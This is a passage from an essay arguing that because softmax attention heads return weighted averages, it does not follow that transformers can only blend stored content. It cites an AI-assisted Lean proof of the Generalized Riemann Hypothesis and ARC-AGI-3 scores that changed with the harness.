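None of these successes came from a single attention step. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. If each line has ten tokens and the model has 16,128 attention heads, as the largest Llama 3.1 model does, writing out the proof once would take about 2.8 trillion weighted averages, because each head computes one for every token. This count excludes the reasoning and failed attempts, as well as the work of the feed-forward layers.

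Checking also explains some of the success. A system that proposes many proofs and keeps the ones that Lean accepts can succeed even if most of its proposals are wrong. But the proposals can't just be random guesses. There are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 50, so a random search would never find even a proof this short. The model has to narrow the search enormously, and a correct proof doesn't show which parts of the model did this.

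The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a model's score can change greatly while its attention operation stays the same. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with more than one harness, the software that connects a model to a game. At each of the settings below, the model scored far higher with the harness that preserved its reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with reasoning preserved |
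|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed the same effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one setting that preserved the model's reasoning and another that condensed long histories. With both on, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

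GPT-6 Astra scored higher with a harness that let it reuse conclusions it had already reached. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness for the higher score, but the harness did not supply the rules of the games, so the model and its memory produced the score together. A person would also do much worse on a long puzzle if they forgot most of their reasoning after every move.

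These results can't show whether a particular head blends several values or copies one. A machine that reads its memory by exact lookup can still run any program, so a system could prove a new theorem even if every head returned a single value. Frieder's system is built on a language model with sparse attention, in which each token reads only a selection of the earlier ones. Its high scores suggest that a system can learn new games without giving every token some weight, but its heads may still average the tokens they select.

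The proofs undermine the common argument that a transformer can only produce blends of what it has stored because each attention head returns a weighted average. Every softmax head does return a weighted average, but the conclusion is false if it means that a transformer can't find a proof nobody had written. If it means only that every new proof depends in some way on earlier knowledge, it is also true of human mathematicians, so this dependence isn't specific to softmax attention.
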